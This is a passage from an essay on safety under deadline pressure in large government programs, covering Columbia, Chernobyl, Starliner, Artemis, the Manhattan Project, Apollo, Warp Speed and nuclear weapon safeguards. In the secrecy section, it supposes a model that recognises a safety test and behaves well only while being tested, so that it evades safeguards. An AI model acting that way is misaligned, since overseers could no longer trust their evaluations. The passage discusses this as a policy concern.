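None of NASA's cameras had a clear view of the impact, and one that might have helped was out of focus. US military sensors could photograph a Shuttle in orbit, and three separate requests for such pictures began within the first six days. They came from the photo analysts, an engineering manager at a contractor, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-led the Debris Assessment Team, which was studying the strike.

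On January 22 the military began preparing to take the pictures. Ham asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, and all said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it, and a liaison officer later asked the military to help make sure future requests came through official channels.

Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought it was something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. The team then heard that it must show a "mandatory need". To get pictures, it had to prove that the damage was dangerous, which it could not do without the pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger flew. Rocha wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering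 on irresponsible" and showed a printed copy to a colleague, but he never sent it.

Managers gave two reasons for not pursuing the pictures: they would not be sharp enough, and nothing could be done about any damage they showed. Nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp the pictures would be, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had asked.

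The second reason was also untested. NASA studied it after the accident, at the Board's request, and concluded that workers could have had Atlantis ready by February 10. Columbia's crew could have survived until February 15, when the supplies that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air would have run out. A rescue would have required a flawless countdown and would have exposed a second crew to the same foam hazard. NASA would also have had to confirm the damage before January 22, the day it cancelled the request.

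### A damage model outside its range

Engineers at Boeing estimated the damage with an equation called Crater, which they normally used for small pieces of ice. It gives the depth p to which a piece of debris digs into a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × t^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is its speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and t are the strength and density of the tile. For pieces of the same shape, depth grows in proportion to diameter. The Board compared the limits within which engineers had checked the equation with the values they used for Columbia:

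| | Checked range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1–3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4–2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were all within the range tested, but the piece was 400 times larger than anything in the tests. The Crater equation predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The engineers discounted this because the equation ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile and had overestimated the damage from small pieces. Nobody had tested whether it also overestimated the damage from large ones. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here, but did not consult the more experienced group in California that had just handed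 over the work.

The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A formula based on ice impacts indicated that debris would go through it at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios foam hit it at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that 21 degrees would be safe because foam is lighter than ice. After the accident, the Board had foam fired at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

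The engineers made these mistakes themselves. Even a manager who listened carefully would have heard that the team's analysis showed no danger to the flight, but also that the team wanted pictures because it did not fully trust that analysis.

### From forty minutes to three

On January 24 the team spent about 40 minutes briefing the manager who would report to Ham's group. One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, the team's estimate at the time, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information who analyzed the slide for the Board, suggested that a better title would say the review showed two damage models to be irrelevant. The team had also considered including a slide asking for pictures, but left it out.

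An hour later the manager summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He did mention "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and the manager said yes. Nobody asked a technical question. The minutes of the meeting left out the foam strike. The night before the meeting, a flight director had emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

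Ham had received a general warning two days earlier, when another manager emailed her that NASA had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris. The warning was urgent because the calculation was far outside its tested range and the engineers who made it still wanted pictures, but neither detail reached her. At NASA's Langley center, a landing-gear specialist simulated a landing with two flat tires, working after hours because astronauts were using the simulator. He sent his favorable results to a wide group but the worst ones only to his managers and a few colleagues.

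### Why the causes of Challenger were still there

In 1986, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and independent of the programs it checked. NASA created the office within weeks, but its head could only set policy and did not run the safety staff at the centers where the work took place, who still got most of their money from the programs they were judging. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the Board found much the same arrangement in 2003. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston advised the Shuttle program on safety and also ran the review that was supposed to check that advice independently.

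The safety staff could do little analysis of their own, so in meetings the program's engineers nearly always knew more than they did. During Columbia's flight, the safety staff attended the important meetings but were mostly silent. When NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the possible request for pictures, he deferred to the Shuttle managers.

NASA had also waived its requirements for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. Since 2001, NASA had required Boeing to analyze hazards only to the Shuttle's separate parts, not to the Shuttle as a whole. This requirement did not cover hazards in which one part damages another, such as foam from a tank hitting a wing.

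The Board concluded that one program held all the authority over schedule, cost, safety and waivers. Replacing the managers would therefore not have been enough, because their successors would have had the same launch dates to meet and the same power to waive the rules for themselves.

### Chernobyl: a defect the operators did not understand

On April 26, 1986, less than three months after Challenger, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button on reactor 4. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

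Two features of the design made this possible. The cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, so when water boiled into steam the power tended to rise. The control rods, which slowed the reaction, had graphite sections beneath the part that absorbed neutrons. Once operators had pulled the rods almost all the way out, reinserting them first replaced water at the bottom of the reactor with graphite, which briefly increased the power there. That night the operators were running a test at low power and had withdrawn nearly all the rods to keep the reactor going.

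In August 1986 the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented his government's account of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he acknowledged that steam could raise the reactor's power but mainly blamed flagrant violations of the safety rules. A group of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report on this account. In 1992 the IAEA published the group's revision, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), which gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to what its designers had known.

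Tests at a plant in Lithuania had revealed the problem with the rods in 1983. The designers told the other plants that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but they never imposed the limits. An earlier warning had come in 1975, when a local power surge ruptured a fuel channel at the Leningrad plant. That plant belonged to the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. Chernobyl's staff did not learn what had caused the Leningrad accident.

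The plants had therefore received some information, but the operators did not know that the shutdown button could increase the power. They broke a rule about how many rods to keep in the reactor, but their instructions did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on following it.

The revision did not clear the operators, and the IAEA presented it as an update that did not change the group's general conclusions about the causes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for his part in the accident, thought it conceded too little. In Nuclear Engineering International, he questioned how much closer to the truth the experts had come, and said he had written to the IAEA in 1987 to correct one of their errors, about where the cooling water began to boil. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl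 Accident 1986*, an industry account, still attributes the accident to both a flawed design and inadequately trained staff. The two causes overlap, because nobody could train operators to avoid a danger that the designers had not properly explained.

### What secrecy does to learning

NASA lost track of its warnings in a largely open program, so this kind of failure does not require secrecy, but secrecy removes some of the ways to catch it. An operator at Chernobyl could not read about Leningrad in a journal or hear about it from a foreign engineer. Outside experts who tried to explain the disaster had to start from the Soviet government's version, and they took about six years to publish a corrected account. The investigation of Columbia began within two hours of the accident, and its findings were public in about seven months.

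Some confidentiality helps. The Board took statements from many Shuttle workers off the record so that they would speak more frankly. Their managers did not learn who had spoken, whereas Soviet secrecy hid the facts about a hazard from the people exposed to it.

A national AI project would probably be classified, if only to stop rivals from stealing its models. One team might discover that a model can recognize a certain safety test and behaves well only while taking it. Other teams and private companies might still be relying on that test because they aren't cleared to read about the problem. Columbia's managers made a similar mistake when they dismissed pictures whose quality they weren't cleared to know.

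Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was at Chernobyl. Hiding the rod defect from Soviet operators protected almost nothing of military value, but a detailed account of how a model evades its safeguards could help someone who wants to misuse it. A project could reduce the conflict between secrecy and warning by classifying the method of evasion but still telling everyone who relies on the test that it has failed. It could also clear some outside experts to read the full evidence. Neither step would happen by default, because officials can be punished for releasing a secret but usually can't be blamed for withholding a warning until something goes wrong.

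### NASA's reforms after 2003

The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the Shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each flight was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The US Navy's nuclear submarine program was one of the models.

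NASA opened an engineering and safety center in 2003 that could run its own tests for any program. It also gave senior engineers and safety officers a line of authority separate from program management, so they could take a dispute over a requirement as far as the Administrator. Shuttle crews began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and NASA prepared plans to rescue a stranded crew.

The Shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the risk had stayed at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68 percent. NASA's behavior in 2005 is more informative. On the first flight after the accident, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank and missed the Shuttle. NASA stopped flying for almost a year and removed that section of foam. After the October 2002 foam loss,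 it had launched again within seven weeks.

### Starliner

NASA had to apply the reforms to a different kind of program when it began paying companies to carry its astronauts. On June 5, 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took off for the space station with two astronauts on its first crewed test. As it approached the station, it could no longer maneuver fully, but it regained control before docking. NASA had planned a stay of eight to 14 days but kept the capsule there longer while engineers tested thrusters on the ground, then brought it back empty in September. The astronauts returned in March 2025 in a SpaceX capsule.

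In February 2026 NASA released the findings of an independent investigation, which blamed hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to qualify parts for flight, and poor leadership and culture. The Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the hardware was not the most troubling failure, and that NASA had let its goal of having two companies able to fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category and the one it had applied to Challenger and Columbia, according to Smithsonian magazine. Boeing replied, in a statement that KQ2 quoted, that it had made technical progress and "driven significant cultural changes".

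The engineers' doubts did affect the most important decision, because NASA refused to bring the astronauts home in a capsule it did not trust. That decision was easier than it would have been in 2003, since another company's spacecraft was available. The pressure came from the goal of having a second company that could reach the station, which also has a safety benefit because NASA can use it if the first can't fly. An independent authority that guards only against pressure from launch dates could miss this. NASA also took 20 months to call the flight a mishap, which resembles the 2002 decision to label the foam loss an "action".

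### The Artemis heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew in late 2022, on the Artemis I mission. When it returned, engineers found that charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*, published by the NASA Office of Inspector General in May 2024, reported this damage along with melted bolts and 24 faults in power distribution. The office, which does not answer to the Artemis program, warned that a repeat "could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*).

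On Artemis I, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and came down again. In December 2024 NASA announced that gas had built up inside the heat shield during this maneuver and cracked it. NASA could redesign the shield or change the capsule's return path. It postponed the next mission, kept the same shield and planned a different path. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called this "playing Russian roulette", according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

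Artemis II carried its crew around the Moon and splashed down safely on April 10, 2026. After a first inspection, NASA said the heat shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", as Gizmodo reported in *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?*.

The safe return does little to settle the argument. Even if the risk of death had been one in six, as in Russian roulette, the crew would have had an 83 percent chance of surviving. The condition of the shield is better evidence, because NASA had predicted that the new path would prevent a repeat of the earlier damage. Orion also met the conditions NASA had planned for, entering the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed, according to the agency. But a first look can miss damage below the surface, and WFTV reported that month that X-rays and other measurements were still to come.

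NASA handled this hazard better than it had foam. It treated the damage as a fault to explain, spent two years looking for the cause, and delayed a prominent mission. But it still flew people behind a shield it had already decided to modify for later flights.

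## Programs that met urgent deadlines: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Covid vaccines

Governments have also produced exact technical results quickly. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb less than three years after the US Army took charge of the work. Apollo landed people on the Moon before the end of the decade, the deadline President Kennedy had set. Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid vaccines, had two vaccines in use within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. All three programs saved time by paying for work they might have to throw away, and they mostly kept the tests that would show whether their products worked.

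### Three years of committees

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee in October, and its first grant was $6,000 the following February. The American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists three official bodies that handled uranium research in turn before the Army took over in mid-1942, and a fourth that reviewed their work.

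Vannevar Bush, an engineer, took charge of government war research in June 1940. He could not easily judge the physics himself, and the physicists who urged him to hurry wanted money for their own laboratories. In 1941 he asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history (Gosling 2010), describes the Academy's first two reports as disappointments to Bush. The Academy expected no bomb before 1945 in one report and promised no immediate applications in the other.

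A British report changed his mind that July. It estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, recommended a way to produce it and predicted a bomb in about two years. The work took four years, and the Americans later used three production methods that the report had dismissed. But the report's claims were specific enough to check, and a third academy panel confirmed the main ones. The engineers on that panel refused to estimate time or cost because they had too little data. Its chairman, the physicist Arthur Compton, suggested figures himself, and nobody objected.

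Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in January 1942 and authorized full-scale plants on December 28. By then, more than half the time between Einstein's letter and the bombing of Hiroshima had passed.

### Groves and the contractors

In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the Manhattan Project. His predecessor had delayed buying a site in Tennessee to study it further. Within two days Groves had moved to buy the site and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials.

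Groves had White House backing and almost no other supervision. Bush had told Roosevelt that defending the budget before Congress would ruin the project's secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The cost rose from Bush's guess of $400 million to about $2 billion without a public debate.

Groves was not a physicist, and the physicists were often guessing. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, and they said their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes him comparing himself to a caterer told to expect anywhere from ten to a thousand guests. He went ahead anyway, and gave the Chicago scientists a week to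 choose a reactor design themselves, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none. Before he committed the money, he also sent a chemical engineer from MIT and three DuPont employees to inspect the laboratories.

Besides DuPont, the main contractors included Stone & Webster, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide, which worked on the uranium plants. DuPont had told Groves that it thought the chance of producing plutonium in quantity by 1945 was low. It did the work for its costs plus one dollar. Wellerstein points out that about 80 percent of the project's money went to the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and only 4 percent to the laboratory at Los Alamos. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI or some other problem usually picture a scientific effort rather than an industrial one.

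Some Chicago scientists resented becoming, in effect, consultants to DuPont, but the arrangement meant that two groups with different training examined each design. DuPont's engineers at first preferred to cool the reactors with helium. When the scientists proposed water, Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated the work for DuPont, had doubts about their design but decided that DuPont's was worse.

Groves also skipped the small pilot plant that manufacturers normally build first, taking the main uranium plants straight from laboratory experiments to full-scale construction. Late in 1943 the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge started up with leaking tanks, failed welds and magnets that shorted out because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil. Groves had to shut down the first unit, and the first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The engineers had to learn on urgently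 needed equipment what they would have learned from a pilot plant. DuPont did insist on a smaller plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, where engineers found that one of the chemical processes planned for Hanford was unsuitable for a later stage, early enough to substitute another.

### Several routes at once

In May 1942 a committee compared four ways of making material for a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, it found no front runner and recommended pushing all four toward production. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, warned that by dropping any too early "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves dropped the centrifuge that November because its parts kept failing, and built plants for the other three.

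Management researchers call this a parallel strategy. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe it as continuing two or more approaches to the same goal until a clear choice is possible. The Manhattan Project never reached a clear choice. By the spring of 1944, neither of its uranium plants was on course to produce enough enriched uranium. That June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, suggested adding a method the Navy had been developing, which the uranium committee had passed over in 1940. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could then enrich its product further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant 21 times the size of the Navy's, and by the spring of 1945 the three plants were working in sequence, each supplying the next.

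In the Manhattan Project, Groves and Oppenheimer combined technical approaches, moved people between them and added one they had earlier rejected. Lenfle argues that earlier writers misread the project as a race in which managers wait to pick the winner. Groves and Oppenheimer could combine the uranium plants because each enriched uranium to a different level, so one plant's output could be another's raw material. A program whose teams produce results that can't be combined would have to choose between them.

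### The arithmetic of parallel paths

If each route has a chance p of working, and the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one of n routes works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If three independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of working, all three fail one time in eight, so the program succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. This calculation no longer holds if the routes share an assumption that may be false. If there is a 30 percent chance of a flaw that would defeat all three, the program succeeds only when the flaw is absent and at least one route works. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.875, or about 61 percent.

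A fourth route would raise the chance of success only to about 66 percent, and no number of routes could raise it above 70. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would raise it to 74 percent with just three routes. The Manhattan Project faced this kind of shared problem in 1943, when Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, which made every plant too small.

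Both calculations assume that the program can tell which route has worked. If three teams each hand over a result and nobody can test them, an official who picks one at random is right half the time, exactly as if the government had paid for one team. A poor test recovers only part of the benefit. Suppose a test approves every result that works and also half of those that don't, and the official picks at random from whatever passes:

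| Situation | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, reliable test | 50% | 87.5% |
| 30% chance of a shared flaw, reliable test | 35% | 61% |
| Independent routes, test that passes half of the failures | 50% | 66% |
| Independent routes, no test | 50% | 50% |

In the third case, the government also has about a one-in-three chance of adopting a result that has passed its test but does not work. The Manhattan Project seldom had this problem, because its staff could measure how much uranium a plant had enriched and see whether a reactor ran.

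### The route that failed

Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs. The simpler one had priority for both uranium and plutonium, and a small group studied the harder one as a backup. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its staff had previously worked with tiny samples made another way, and the reactor plutonium had a property that would stop the simpler design from working. Repeated measurements until July gave the same result. On July 17 the project's leaders decided not to use the simpler design with plutonium, although they had spent millions of dollars on plutonium production and nobody knew whether the backup could work.

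Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in about two weeks and moved most of its resources to the backup. He also planned for the chance that the measurements might be wrong. He wrote to Groves that he would close the old program in a way that let the laboratory restart it at any time in the following month and lose no more than a month.

NASA's managers had years of evidence about damage to the Shuttle's O-rings and kept flying. Oppenheimer and Groves accepted bad news about their plutonium bomb within three months, under a deadline at least as urgent. One reason for the difference is that a Shuttle with a damaged seal usually returned safely, so a manager could discount the damage and still launch on time. A plutonium bomb that did not explode would not have met any deadline. Having a backup project also helped, because the people whose project was cancelled could move to it.

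### Spare capacity at Hanford

The first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, began running just after midnight on September 27, 1944. After about three hours its power started to fall, and it eventually stopped. The next morning its power recovered, then fell again. Physicists worked out that the reactor was producing xenon, which absorbed the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Nobody had detected the effect in earlier reactors, which ran at much lower power.

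The physicists had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 channels of fuel, but DuPont had built 2,004. Operators added fuel until the reactor overcame the xenon. Bankoff, who worked on the project, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that the power held steady with around 1,950 channels loaded, which used about nine-tenths of the spare channels.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work and added a third to the calculated size, as chemical engineers normally did. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* credits another DuPont engineer, George Graves, who thought the scientists might have missed something. In an account published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a colleague of Graves recalled that the two of them had told a senior manager the smaller reactor would probably fail to reach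 its design power. They spoke up just as the shielding blocks were ready to ship, and the company accepted some delay to make the change.

If Bankoff is right, an ordinary engineering habit saved the reactor. The colleague gives more credit to two people who closely studied this particular design. Either way, nobody had predicted the xenon problem, and the margin was barely large enough. According to Gosling, some scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

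### A test before use

The harder bomb design was so new that Oppenheimer asked for a full test. Groves was reluctant because of the cost, but he agreed. On July 16, 1945, at the Trinity site in New Mexico, the device exploded with the force of about 18,600 tons of TNT, nearly four times the 5,000 or so that the laboratory's theorists had expected that spring. An error by the same factor in the other direction would have meant a yield of about 1,300 tons.

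The uranium bomb had no such test. Its designers were confident in the simpler mechanism, and it worked over Hiroshima on August 6.

Whether the Manhattan Project was on time depends on which date we use. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944, but by December he had moved the date to the first half of 1945. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945, and he kept that promise. The project's original purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945. German scientists were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, so the deadline that drove the early work rested on a mistaken belief about Germany's progress.

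### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The deadline gave everyone a reason to find out whether the bomb would work. It gave them much less reason to protect workers and neighbors, because the project could injure people and still finish on time. (Keeping finished weapons from exploding by accident became a field of its own after the war.)

The Manhattan Project took real safety precautions. Compton set up a health division in 1942 that studied radiation hazards and set limits on emissions, and planners put the plutonium works far from any large town. But in November 1942 Groves learned that Compton was building the first experimental reactor under the stands of a Chicago stadium and had not told him or the scientific committee in charge. Groves spent several days reviewing the danger with scientists including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, both leaders of the same project, and concluded that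 it was small. The reactor ran safely on December 2.

That summer, the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether an atomic explosion could start nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, because the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions supplied it. The formal report, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. It found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature considered, even on assumptions that exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, which no bomb then planned could reach. The report concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but also that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

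Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Bethe rejected that figure in 1976 and wrote that ignition was impossible. The physicists were right, but they could not test their answer without running the risk, and the people who checked the calculation were also building the bomb.

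Physicists at Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a later calculation. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million because an ingredient they had assumed would remain almost inert also reacted. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

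The two fatal accidents with plutonium at Los Alamos came after the deadline had passed. On August 21, 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core and died of radiation sickness 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules and required at least two people to be present. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to colleagues with the same core, using a screwdriver to keep two parts of the apparatus slightly apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The laboratory replaced hands-on experiments of this kind with remote-controlled ones only after Slotin's death.

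Scientists worked by hand during the war partly because it was quick. They continued after the hurry had passed, even after the practice had killed a colleague, so habits formed under a deadline can outlast it.

The people living around the Trinity site did not know about the test. The Army had teams measuring radiation and was ready to evacuate the area, but it was also under pressure to keep to the date, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a bomb. Rain delayed the test by only an hour and a half. Radioactive dust then fell on ranches and small towns. The Army evacuated nobody and falsely said that an ammunition store had exploded. A study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, completed in 2010, found that radiation in some public areas had reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed. It also found that nobody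 had properly assessed how much radioactive material residents took in through food, milk and water. Congress first made residents eligible for compensation in 2025.

### Apollo after the fire

In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended. On January 27, 1967, a fire killed three astronauts inside an Apollo capsule during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inward, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

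NASA flew no astronauts for another 20 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while the spacecraft was on the launch pad. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the end of the decade.

Work on the rest of the program had continued during the pause. NASA made three uncrewed flights between November 1967 and April 1968 to test its largest rocket and the lunar lander. The lander was already late, so part of the pause overlapped with that delay. Money also helped, since NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending in 1966.

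NASA also took risks to recover time. On the rocket's second flight, two engines shut down early and a third failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground. NASA then put a crew on the rocket's next flight, in December 1968, and sent them around the Moon without a lander, which was not yet ready. The crew returned safely but, as with Artemis II, a safe return is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

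Apollo shows that a program can stop for safety and still meet its deadline. It is weaker evidence that managers will stop when somebody warns them, because NASA stopped only after a fire had killed three astronauts. In December 1965 the program's director, Samuel Phillips, had sent the capsule's manufacturer a harsh review of its management and workmanship. A Senate committee later found no connection between the faults in the review and the fire, but it criticized NASA for not telling Congress about those faults.

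### Operation Warp Speed

A company normally waits for the results of a vaccine trial before it pays for mass production, since most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, removed that wait by paying companies to prepare factories and make doses while their large trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money and throw the doses away. People outside the trials would not get a vaccine until regulators had seen the trial results.

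The program backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. This protected it against the failure of any one technology, but all six vaccines trained the immune system to attack the same protein on the surface of the virus. If that had been the wrong target, all six might have failed. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had made this unlikely, so the shared risk was smaller than it would have been with a wholly new kind of virus.

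The trials gave results so clear that neither the companies nor the officials in charge of the schedule could argue about what they meant. Pfizer, which had accepted an advance order for its vaccine but no government money for development, enrolled about 44,000 volunteers and gave half of them a placebo. Of the 170 people who fell ill with Covid after the full course, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. That made the vaccine about 95 percent effective, far above the 50 percent minimum that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set in June.

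The date was also under political pressure. In October the FDA told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose before asking for emergency authorization. The White House objected because the rule made it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on November 3. The FDA published the rule anyway and authorized the first two vaccines in December. It could do this because it had its own legal authority and did not answer to the managers of Warp Speed, although the President could fire its head.

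Production went less well than the trials. The government had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. A factory in Baltimore was making two of the vaccines at once, and in early 2021 ingredients from one contaminated a batch of the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the mistake before any of those doses reached the public. Of the six vaccines, three had US authorization by the end of February 2021, a fourth got it in 2022, and the other two never did.

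The trials could not rule out very rare harms. About 20,000 people received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in its main trial, and a trial of that size will usually miss a side effect that occurs in a few people per million. One volunteer developed an unusual blood clot, and the company paused the trial for 11 days in October 2020, but investigators could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine had caused it. In April 2021, after six similar cases among nearly 7 million doses, US health agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning about the clots.

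## Safety as a numerical requirement: nuclear weapons

The US government requires that a nuclear weapon in a plane crash or a fire have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. Nobody can run enough trials to find out whether a weapon meets this limit, so engineers have to use its design to argue that it does.

Officials use "surety" to mean the combined safety, security, control and reliability of nuclear weapons. Safety means preventing accidental nuclear explosions and releases of radioactive material. Security keeps unauthorized people away from the weapons, control prevents anyone from using one without orders, and reliability means that a weapon works when the President orders its use. Some official definitions leave out the weapon's reliability. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the annual report to the President for 1988 from the U.S. Departments of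 Defense and Energy, listed safety, security, control and the reliability of the people who handle the weapons.

Reliability can conflict with safety. A weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise, but almost any device that blocks an accidental explosion can also fail and block an intended one. Weaver describes one such dispute from the late 1950s in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would respond only to the conditions of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia's engineers weakened their case by calling the switches "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that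 obtains declassified documents.

### Three crashes

In early US weapons, the nuclear material stayed outside the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military began to receive weapons with the material sealed inside. These were ready for immediate use but depended on switches and similar devices for safety. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental explosion a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Sandia's experts were less confident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a 1959 study in which they called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as weapons had to be ready for use.

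On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with the force of about 4 million tons of TNT. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion before a switch in the "safe" position stopped the sequence. The other fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to the armed position but also broke the contacts the switch needed to work.

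Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb, three of which the accident had damaged or activated. He wrote that one simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". On other aircraft, shorted wires or human error had left the same kind of switch in the wrong position during flight. Sandia's investigators had pointed out in 1961 that the switch worked as its designers intended. Both descriptions are accurate, but Jones's is more worrying because a single event defeated three of the four safeguards at Goldsboro. Four safeguards give much better protection than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. As the aircraft came apart, it pulled out safety pins that were meant to come out only when the crew intended to use the bomb.

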